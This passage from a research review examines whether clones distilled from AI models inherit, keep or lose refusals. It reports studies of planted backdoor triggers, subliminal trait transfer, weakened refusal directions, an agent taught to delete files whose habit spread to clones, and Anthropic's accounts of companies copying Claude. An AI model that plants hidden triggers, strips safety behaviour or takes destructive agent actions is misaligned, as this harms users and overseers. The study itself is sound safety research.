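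To guarantee that the clone reproduces at least 95% of those refusals, the permitted distance must be 5% of 1 in 10,000, or 0.000005, which is 2,000 times smaller than 0.01. If the number of queries grew with the square of 1/η, the stricter guarantee would take 4 million times as many. The December theorem gives this guarantee only if the teacher's matrix is close enough to low rank, because the error bound depends on how good the low-rank approximation is.

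The learner in the December paper also builds its queries mainly from the teacher's own text. Each query joins pieces of two texts sampled from the teacher, with up to two arbitrary tokens added. If a password or a dangerous request almost never appears in those samples, the learner is unlikely to test the behaviour it triggers.

These theorems give worst-case guarantees. A clone could satisfy them and still miss a rare refusal, though it may do better in practice. Experiments with planted behaviours show when a clone can learn a behaviour from the teacher's probabilities on text that doesn't trigger it.

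### When a planted behaviour reaches the clone

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, used six Llama 2 teachers that other researchers had altered to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The team trained a clone of each teacher on its output probabilities, using ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The triggers appeared in at most about 1% of these instructions.

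Output probabilities alone didn't transfer the planted behaviours to the clones. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of 300 harmful requests, while no clone did so for more than 5.7%. The teacher with the strongest planted behaviour answered harmfully 12.7% of the time without the trigger and 93.3% with it, while its clone went from 1.3% to 2.0%. In three of the six clones, the trigger didn't raise the rate.

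The result changed when the trigger consisted of parts that were common in the clone's training text. Up to about 60% of the clones' replies to triggered requests were then harmful, compared with about 10% for clones of unaltered teachers, or 20% after training on mathematics. De Muri and colleagues explain that each common part shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, even though the teacher's replies look normal. Over many examples, the clone can learn to associate the parts with the behaviour, even if it rarely or never sees the complete trigger.

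Mansurov and colleagues used the same idea to compare a planted refusal with knowledge of test questions. Their teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each teacher, some clones started from the model the teacher had been before its special training, and others started from a smaller model in the same family. The clones learned from either 3,000 answers to general questions from the public Dolly collection or 3,000 number sequences from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from apparently unrelated data. For each kind of data, the researchers trained some clones on the teacher's text and others on its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

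Dividing the clone's gain by the teacher's puts the two properties on the same scale. Special training raised the Qwen teacher's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 24.20% to 56.57%, a gain of 32.37 points. A clone of the same size trained on Dolly text gained 3.07 points, about 9% of the teacher's gain. The planted refusal rose from 0% to 99% of triggered prompts in the teacher and to 3% in the clone, about 3% of the teacher's gain. When the clone was trained with output probabilities, it achieved 17% of the teacher's gain on GPQA and 70% on the refusal.

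The table gives these shares for all four clones, using the trigger made of common words. A negative number means the clone ended below its starting model.

| Property and clone | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers | Text, Dolly | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 11% | 9% | 16% | 11% |
| GPQA, Gemma-4B | 6% | −1% | 19% | 19% |
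| GPQA, Gemma-2B | 11% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Refusal, Qwen3-1.7B | 1% | 9% | 3% | 70% |
| Refusal, Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19% |
| Refusal, Gemma-4B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 85% |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | 1% | 1% | −2% | 56% |

When trained on the teacher's written answers to Dolly questions, all four clones acquired more of the GPQA gain than of the planted refusal. When trained on the teacher's output probabilities for the same questions and answers, all four acquired more of the refusal. Whether the refusal was harder to copy than test knowledge therefore depended on the type of access.

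The clones trained on probabilities also learned when to refuse. The Qwen3-1.7B clone refused 69% of prompts with the trigger and 5% without it. For the Gemma-4B clone, the rates were 85.5% and 4%. Some refusals were worded as if the trigger were a mistake in the request. One clone declined to write a database query, saying that the trigger word was not valid in the query language. An inspector could easily mistake such a refusal for a sensible check on the input.

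Training on text may also have made the clones slightly more likely to produce the planted refusal. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability each clone assigned to the tokens of the refusal sentence when the trigger was present. For Qwen3-1.7B, the typical probability per token was about 0.7% before copying, 11% after training on Dolly text and 35% after training on Dolly probabilities. The text-trained clone still almost never refused. Some of its increase may come from learning the general style of the replies, which the researchers didn't rule out by repeating the measurement with a clone of an unaltered teacher.

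### How much the trigger matters

Mansurov and colleagues also tried three triggers rare in ordinary text: a made-up word and two five-digit numbers. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that the four clones refused.

| Trigger | Before copying | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
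| One five-digit number | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| Another five-digit number | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 23.1% |
| Several common words | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

Text transferred none of the four refusals. Probabilities on Dolly questions transferred the refusal with the common-word trigger more than twice as well as the others, which supports De Muri and colleagues' explanation. The refusals with numeric triggers transferred best through number sequences, probably because those sequences are full of digits. But a single Gemma clone that refused 35% of the time accounts for much of that difference.

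Rare triggers still worked in more than a fifth of cases when Mansurov and colleagues trained clones on Dolly probabilities, whereas De Muri and colleagues saw almost no transfer. The planted behaviours may explain the difference. Mansurov and colleagues' clones had to refuse, which chat models can already do, while De Muri and colleagues' clones had to answer harmful requests, which went against their starting model's safety training. The studies also used different models and data, so this explanation is a guess.

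Real refusals may resemble the common-word trigger more than the made-up word. A request for help making a bomb shares words with questions about mining, history and fireworks, and a teacher may give a refusal slightly more probability on those questions too. If so, a clone trained on probabilities could learn something about the refusal without any dangerous queries. The same might be true of judgment in rare cases, such as whether to delete the only record of a legal dispute, since files, deletion and legal disputes all come up separately in ordinary work. But that judgment depends on what the details mean in combination, and neither study tested a behaviour of that kind.

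### How far the comparison can be trusted

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the Qwen3-1.7B clone's gain of 3.07 points amounts to about six more correct answers. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average, and luck could easily move a guesser's score by three points. The pattern across clones is stronger evidence, since all four improved after training on Dolly text, by an average of 4.81 points. However, most of the experiments were single training runs.

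The GPQA teachers had also trained on the test questions. Their gains reflect memorised answers as well as any general knowledge of science, and copying those answers isn't the same as copying a skill. The researchers picked the version of each teacher that scored highest on the test, which probably inflated the teacher's gain and made the clone's share of it look smaller.

ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, avoids the problem of memorised answers because the teachers trained on separate questions. Training raised the Qwen3-1.7B teacher's score by 6.91 points, and the clone of the same size acquired 62% of that gain from Dolly text and 64% from Dolly probabilities. The share from probabilities was close to the refusal's 70%. Judged by ARC, the planted refusal was much harder to copy from text than the capability was, but about equally hard to copy from probabilities. The Gemma teacher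 scored slightly lower on ARC than its starting model, so it had no gain to copy.

Some of the clones' improvement did not come from the teachers' special training. When Qwen3-0.6B learned from number sequences written by an ordinary teacher, its GPQA score rose by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 points when the teacher was specially trained. With Dolly text, the ordinary teacher produced no gain and the specially trained one produced a gain of 5.05 points. The Dolly results are therefore stronger evidence than the number-sequence results that knowledge was transferred.

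The refusal also differs from a trained value in that its trigger was arbitrary, so the teacher didn't have to judge whether a request was dangerous. Developers usually train a model on many kinds of dangerous request, which could affect its output probabilities more broadly than one planted sentence does.

### What commercial interfaces return

Whoever runs the teacher can see all its probabilities, so these results apply directly to companies that distil their own models and to anyone who copies a model with openly published parameters. Customers of closed models see much less. OpenAI's developer reference lists an option to include log probabilities with a reply, and the code of the AI SDK, a software library for calling models, limits these to the 20 most likely tokens per position. OpenAI's reference also describes the model's reasoning tokens as available in encrypted form, which a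 clone couldn't train on.

Access to log probabilities also varies by model. A user reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that, with reasoning switched off, requests for 20 log probabilities worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to get log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, also through a cloud service, and the documentation of LangChain, another software library, gives a range of 1 to 20 tokens per step. But in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer reported that a newer Google interface lacked the settings for requesting them. Google had also limited their use earlier. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of a Gemini 1.5 model described reaching the daily limit after three calls.

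A list of 20 tokens is far shorter than the complete list in the theorems or the 1,000 tokens per position in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments. Any token with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, must be among the top 20. A less likely token may be missing, so a copier could miss the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in the probability of "Sorry". The relative probabilities of the listed tokens might still contain some traces of refusals, but the 70% transfer to the Qwen clone does not show how much would transfer to a customer's clone from only 20 tokens. The planted refusals suggest that when an interface returns only text, a copier has to trigger a rare behaviour to teach it to the clone.

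## What training on harmless answers does to a clone's refusals

Someone copying a teacher model's medical or programming skills can send it thousands of questions without seeing a refusal. The clone will still refuse some dangerous requests. Those refusals may come from the model the copier started with, or from traces of the teacher's caution in its harmless answers. Training on those answers may also have weakened the clone's tendency to refuse.

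### Inheriting, keeping and losing refusals

A clone inherits its teacher's caution if copying a cautious teacher makes it more cautious than copying a careless one. It keeps its starting model's refusals if they survive the training regardless of the teacher. It loses refusals if training on harmless answers makes it comply with dangerous requests that the starting model refused. All three effects can occur in the same clone, so testing the clone alone can't separate them.

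Separating them takes two more measurements. One is of the starting model. The other is of a control clone, trained in the same way on harmless answers from a source that lacks the teacher's disposition. If *s*, *c* and *t* are the shares of harmful requests that the starting model, the control clone and the teacher's clone answer, then

$$t - s = (c - s) + (t - c),$$

where *c* − *s* is the effect of training on harmless answers in general and *t* − *c* is the effect of this teacher in particular.

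*Mechanist* (2026) reports all three measurements for questions about laboratory safety that combined text and images. The starting model gave unsafe answers to 20.3% of the questions, and a clone of a regular teacher did so for 18.3%. A clone of an altered teacher gave unsafe answers to 48.6%, although its training data was also safe. Training in general therefore lowered the rate by 2 points, and using the altered teacher instead of the regular one raised it by about 30.

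Even a starting model with no safety training needs testing for refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found that models with only their initial training on text refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. The web text used to train some of those models may have included chatbot refusals. Pythia 12B, which was trained on a text collection older than ChatGPT, refused 13%, according to a comment by one of the paper's writers. A chat model may refuse few harmful requests even before it is trained on harmless answers. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

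### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a clone can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which Cloud's team told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a clone on the rest, and the clone came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and clone came from the same starting model.

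Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors, which, like the refusal direction, shift a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Telling a model that it loves cats has roughly the same effect as adding a steering vector, because it moves the activity in much the same direction on every prompt. This shift makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways peculiar to that model. A clone with the same starting model can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, so it also learns to favour cats. In a different model, the shift that makes it favour cats has other side effects, so training on the numbers doesn't move the model towards that shift.

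To test this, they trained clones on 10,000 number sequences each. Removing the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the sequences almost completely stopped the trait from transferring. Undoing the clone's shift along the direction it had learned weakened the trait by more than half. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector worked when added directly to the starting model, the more the corresponding clone tended to favour that animal. Four vectors had no effect, and clones didn't acquire those preferences.

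The signal seems to be concentrated in a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers traced the signal to these tokens and found that removing them from training mostly stopped the transfer. Inspecting the meaning of the text doesn't help much. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training clones on a teacher's faithful paraphrases raised their liking for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the trait and by 18.1 when it contradicted the trait.

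Refusals look like a good candidate for this kind of transfer, because harmless answers could teach a clone a small shift along the refusal direction. The shift would make the clone more or less willing to refuse in general, but wouldn't teach it which requests the teacher refuses. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that even with simple preferences, clones sometimes develop traits that are similar but not identical to the teacher's.

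The effect also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. When they trained all the parameters, the clones showed no more of the trait than the starting model. The effect also did not appear with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, although other researchers have reported it with that procedure after tuning the settings.

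### Skills and conditional rules

A refusal is more complicated than a liking for owls because a model has to refuse some requests and not others. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills and conditional rules can pass through unrelated data.

For the skill, the researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words. They then trained a clone on the text of 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The clone's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a slightly different set-up, a control clone trained on the starting model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A clone that started from Nemotron, another developer's model, gained nothing from the teacher's answers, though it learned to count well when trained directly on the task.

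The conditional rule was to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and the teachers did so on 95.5% of such prompts. The clones were trained only on number sequences, which contained no names or French. After learning from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 sequences, they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others. Training on text alone was much less effective. One clone trained this way on 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

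When clones learned from text, then, a skill that the model already partly had transferred with thousands of answers, while an arbitrary conditional rule took millions. The comparison is loose, because the letter-counting clone was a larger model and learned from ordinary prose, but it agrees with Mansurov and colleagues, who found that the refusals they planted transferred readily through probabilities and hardly at all through text. A wholly new skill transferred no better than the rule. When Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a random mathematical function, a clone that learned from text picked up the format of the answers but none of the function.

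Training on harmless answers is therefore a possible but poor way to copy refusals. Millions of these answers might convey only part of one rule, while about 1,100 prompts from a topic list would trigger all 100 kinds of refusal under the earlier assumptions.

### Clones of weakened teachers

König, Kazmi and colleagues applied the idea to real refusals in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the refusals of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting each model's refusal direction at several strengths. These weakened teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and clones trained on the answers. Each clone started as the unweakened version of its teacher. Control clones trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts.

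GPT-4.1 then judged each model's replies to 100 harmful requests. The table gives the shares it called unsafe, leaving out the mildest weakening.

| Strength of weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 clone | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

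The transfer ratio is the clone's increase in unsafe replies over its control, divided by the teacher's increase over its own control. For the weakest Qwen teacher it is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama-2 it reached 0.32. At milder strengths, a Llama-2 teacher that gave unsafe replies to 45% of harmful requests produced a clone that did so for 5%, while Qwen clones lost refusals steadily as their teachers did. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resisted the change until the signal became strong enough.

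The clones began as aligned models, so the study shows that weakness can pass to a clone, but not that a clone can acquire refusals it lacked. The control clones kept nearly all of their refusals, but they had them before they were trained on the 1,000 answers.

Training on harmless answers could plausibly also make a clone more likely to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that, in the two models it examined most closely, chat training strengthened a refusal direction that was already present. If harmless answers can move one clone away from refusal along that direction, they might move another towards it. None of these studies tested this by training a model that doesn't refuse on harmless answers from a teacher that does.

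The Qwen clone's 60% is based on 100 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's replies were broken text, so the figure of 0.32 at that strength is less reliable than the 0.25 at the next strength down. The researchers also had no clones of teachers shifted in a random direction, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the refusal direction itself. Disturbing a teacher in any way might produce answers that damage a clone's refusals.

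### Agents that inherit a habit

Besides refusing harmful requests, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) should take care before irreversible steps. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to do the opposite, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 150 tasks where deleting a file or an account was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports.

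A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "purge". This left 64, 245 and 127 plans in three runs, and the researchers trained clones of the same starting model on them. They then tested the clones on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where both destructive and reversible actions were available. In another test, the clones could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system.

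| Model | Chose a destructive action first, in a written plan | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Clone of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Clone of a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Clone of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Learning from short plans taught the control clones to commit to an action at once, and some of those actions were destructive. The clone of the reversible-action teacher is therefore a better baseline for measuring inheritance than the starting model. The difference from that clone was about 29 points in the written plans and 23 in the simulated system.

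The clones nearly always obeyed when a task expressly forbade destruction, so the new default they had inherited applied only to unclear cases. When a teacher was trained to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, its clones did not learn that rule at all. That teacher had learned its rule less firmly, though, so the trigger may not be the reason the rule failed to transfer.

Chance strongly affected how often the clones chose destruction first. The three clones of the deleting teacher did so on 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials, so a study with one training run could have found almost no effect or a very large one. The researchers also couldn't say what passed the habit on to the clones. A second language model checked 1,200 filtered plans and removed only one, and the transfer didn't fall. The researchers suggest that the filter itself may leak information, because it rejected the teacher's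 plans more often for some tasks than others.

Some of the habit transferred to clones from a different model family. The three Qwen clones of the Llama teacher chose destruction first on 25.5% of trials overall, compared with 16.2% for their starting model, but one of them scored well below the starting model. *Imprinting* gives stronger evidence. Its teachers answered the same science questions correctly but differed in how they handled workplace scenarios in which reaching a goal risked harming people. A harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B chose the safe option in 56.3% of scenarios, and a harm-accepting version did so in 24.9%.

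Clones trained only on the text of the science answers shifted in the same direction. Depending on the teacher, clones built from Qwen2.5-7B chose the safe option in 58.7% or 31.0% of scenarios, a gap 88% as large as the one between the teachers. Clones built from Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another developer, chose it in 51.5% or 28.1%, a gap 75% as large as the teachers'. The effect was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models, and Granite clones showed little of it.

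This doesn't fit the rule that teacher and clone need the same starting model, possibly because reasoning in plain language contains habits of phrasing that any model can learn from, while number sequences contain only one model's quirks. The two Qwen teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions. Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap by 29% for the Qwen clones and 59% for the Granite clones, so other parts of the text must also carry some of the disposition.

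The scenarios are closer to tests of tail-case judgment than refusal tests are, and a copier could get part of the teacher's judgment in them without asking about any such case. But the clones picked up a general tendency, since clones of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant when only property was at risk. A clone could not work out from that tendency which particular files the teacher would keep.

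The clones' refusals of harmful requests did not vary consistently with the teacher. This is little evidence either way on whether clones can inherit refusals, because the two Qwen teachers complied with nearly the same share of requests in HarmBench, a standard test (5.5% and 5.0%).

### A medical clone less safe than its teacher

A clone can become less safe even if the model it copies isn't unsafe. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, a medical model, by sending it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and fine-tuning LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers with LoRA. The training data contained no refusals.

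On 50 harmful medical prompts, an automatic classifier called 86% of the clone's answers unsafe, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the starting model. Jahan and Sun conclude that skill passes to a clone while safety collapses. The clone is probably less safe than the starting model, since the 95% confidence intervals for their rates (about 74% to 93% and 33% to 60%) don't overlap. On 5,000 further prompts, the rates were 65% for the clone, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the starting model. A language model wrote these prompts by rewording existing ones many times, so they cover far fewer than 5,000 separate situations.

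A bigger problem for the conclusion is that the teacher was no safer than the starting model on the larger test, so the clone had almost no extra safety to copy. The teacher's scores are also hard to interpret. It reportedly refused all but 14% of the 50 prompts, yet 66% of its answers were unsafe, so at least half of its answers must have counted as both refusals and unsafe.

The evidence that the teacher's skill passed to the clone is also mixed. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the clone's answers to harmless questions were further from the teacher's than the starting model's were (0.42 against 0.50, where higher is closer). By another measure, they were slightly closer. It is unclear how much data produced the main result. In its comparison of training sizes, the study reports 76% unsafe answers for 5,000 pairs and 86% for 10,000, but no figure for 25,000.

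Jahan and Sun did not train a control clone on harmless medical answers from another source, although the datasets they drew on include answers they could have used. Without that comparison, the extra unsafe answers could come from copying Meditron or from training on any set of medical questions that all receive answers. The clone might also have become better at answering questions of every kind. A starting model that replies to a dangerous request with vague or irrelevant text counts as safe, so it will look less safe once it learns to give relevant answers.

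### Losing refusals without a teacher

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) copied larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models into smaller ones of the same families, with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Both the large and small models had already had safety training before the copying began. The clones were trained on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions with answers. Half of the training signal came from those answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. To provide the missing control, the researchers trained other clones on Dolly's answers alone, with no teacher.

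The researchers also varied the prompt template, the format in which a model receives a conversation. A chat template separates the user's turn from the model's with special markers, which their plain format left out. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with on two tests, both run in the chat format.

| Clone and test | Starting model | No teacher, chat template | Teacher, chat template | Teacher, plain format |
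|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

With the chat template, compliance rose by an average of 15.5 points across the six rows when the clone had a teacher and by 11.8 points when it did not, so training on harmless answers explains about three-quarters of the loss of refusals. The teacher's effect varied by row. It added 17 points to compliance for Llama on HarmBench but reduced it by about 2 for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) likewise notes that later training on apparently harmless data can undermine a model's safety.

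A likely reason is that every example in such data rewards the model for starting an answer rather than declining. The models' internal activity partly supports this. After training with the chat template, the cosine similarity between a clone's refusal direction and its starting model's was 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after training in the plain format. Activity on harmful and harmless prompts was also closer together along that direction.

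The plain format protected refusals less than it appears from the table. When Budathoki and colleagues also tested the models in the plain format, the Llama, Gemma and Qwen clones trained in that format complied with 51%, 41% and 58% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 35%, 20% and 45% for their starting models. These clones lost refusals mainly in the format they were trained in, while clones trained with the chat template lost refusals in both formats.

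The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the template on the clone's side, but their figures suggest that the effect depends on the teacher's template too. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the clone used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did and 51.4% when both did. Llama's compliance on HarmBench did not rise steadily with the share of chat-formatted examples. It was 29.8% with none, 23.1% with half and 39.8% when all the examples had the chat format, so differences of several points between single clones may be noise.

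König and colleagues' control clones lost only one or two points, while these clones lost far more. The control clones learned from answers written by their own starting model, so fitting those answers required little change. These clones learned from answers written by people, in Dolly's case, or by different models, in the teachers' case, so fitting them probably changed the clones more. A copier's clone nearly always learns from a different model, so it is likely to lose some refusals too.

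### What a clean experiment would need

No study described here measured whether training on harmless answers can produce real refusals in a clone that starts with none. A test would need a starting model that has been measured to answer nearly all harmful requests. Pythia 12B, which refuses 13%, might be close enough, but it often writes nonsense. The teacher should refuse at least 95% of harmful requests and answer harmless requests that resemble them. The test also needs a copy of the teacher that has the same skills but doesn't refuse.

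Both models would answer the same harmless questions, and a separate clone would train on each set of answers. A third clone would train on harmless answers written by people. Repeating the experiment with a starting model that already refuses would show how many refusals the training removes. These comparisons would distinguish the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Starting model that rarely refuses | Starting model that already refuses |
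|---|---|---|
| Inheriting | Refusals rise more with the refusing teacher's answers than with the twin's | The clone of the refusing teacher refuses more than the clone of the twin |
| Keeping | Refusals stay near their low starting level | Refusals stay near their high starting level with every source |
| Losing | Little to lose | Refusals fall with every source |

The test set must be larger than in most of these studies. If one clone refuses 5% of harmful requests and another refuses 10%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 430 requests per clone. Jahan and Sun began with 50, and König and colleagues used 100. Dang and colleagues' results also show that each condition needs several training runs. Since LoRA seems to favour subliminal learning, some clones should have all their parameters trained. Some should be trained on text and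 others on probabilities, and some should belong to a different model family from the teacher.

The researchers could express the result as a number of queries by training more clones on small numbers of recorded refusals and finding how many refusals have the same effect as a given number of harmless answers. Suppose 100,000 harmless answers raised a clone's refusals as much as 10 recorded refusals did. If one ordinary query in 10,000 calls for a refusal, 100,000 ordinary queries would also include about 10 refusals. The harmless answers would then double what a copier learns about refusing from ordinary traffic, but the copier could get the same gain with about 10 questions chosen to draw refusals.

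## What companies that copy deployed models ask for

A company that copies a rival's model usually wants to improve a product, so it sends the model queries that draw on the skills the product needs and trains on the answers it likes. These choices can keep a safety behaviour out of the copy's training data even if the rival's model produced it thousands of times. Much of the public evidence on these choices comes from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, which has accused several Chinese competitors of copying those models.

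### The skills the copiers sought

In its first report on such copying, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive questions |
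| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

In a typical prompt, the copier told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Such requests for data analysis will hardly ever trigger a refusal to help with weapons, however many the copier sends.

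Anthropic saw DeepSeek ask Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek wanted a behaviour that its models would show only on certain subjects, and it asked directly for suitable training material instead of waiting for those subjects to come up.

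Long tasks with tools may also provide examples of deference, because a coding agent sometimes has to choose between conflicting instructions or decide whether to ask before deleting a file. Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected many such decisions without trying to, although Anthropic gives no count.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers seven Chinese companies. Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and mainly wanted Claude's written reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic had already described part of this campaign in a June letter to two US senators, which reported 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts. Tom's Hardware covered the letter in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). The think tank SCSP repeats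 the June figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but cautions that nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts.

### How many refusals would turn up unsought

The table multiplies Anthropic's counts by two assumed trigger rates to estimate how many refusals each campaign would have brought in.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Refusals at 1 in 10,000 | Refusals at 1 in a million |
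|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies, February account | 16 million | 1,600 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, February account | 150,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Moonshot, February account | 3.4 million | 340 | 3.4 |
| MiniMax, February account | 13 million | 1,300 | 13 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 340 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 1,210 | 12 |
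| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 2,300 | 23 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 15,100 | 151 |

Each company trains its own clone, so the number of exchanges it collects matters more than the combined 16 million. With 150,000 exchanges, DeepSeek had about an 86% chance of never seeing a behaviour that appears once in a million queries. MiniMax, with 13 million, had about a 2 in a million chance of never seeing it.

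At the higher rate, MiniMax would have received about five times as many safe replies as the 256 that taught Kim and Kim's models to refuse nearly every plainly harmful request. If its clone still didn't refuse such requests, too few queries would be an unlikely cause. The company's choice of prompts, selection of answers or later training would be more likely.

This argument is weaker because the safe replies made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's training data, whereas 1,300 refusals would be 0.01% of MiniMax's. Training on so many harmless answers could remove more of the clone's refusals than the 1,300 examples restore, unless MiniMax gave those examples extra weight.

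An agent may also need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. If MiniMax's tasks took 50 exchanges each, 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks and, at one refusal per 10,000 tasks, yield 26 refusals. The assumed rates describe ordinary queries, but the companies mostly asked about code and reasoning. If those prompts called for a refusal a hundred times less often, all 16 million exchanges would yield 16 refusals instead of 1,600, and the shortage would come from what the companies chose to ask.

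Some of the traffic in the September report was closer to ordinary use. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, and had saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If 1 in 10,000 of those requests called for a refusal, there would be about 30. DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users of coding tools, Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved sessions, and SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers.

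Real customers also bring situations that a copier might never think of. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, supplied surveillance-camera records of one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded. If Moonshot saved the exchange, it got an example of Claude's judgment in a rare case without having to invent the case.

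### Which answers the company keeps

After collecting the answers, a company chooses which ones to train on. Anthropic's accounts don't describe anyone deleting refusals, but ordinary quality checks could remove most of them. For example, a company that keeps programming answers only when the code passes its tests would discard refusals, because they contain no code. Keeping only finished tasks would also remove those in which the teacher model stopped to ask for permission.

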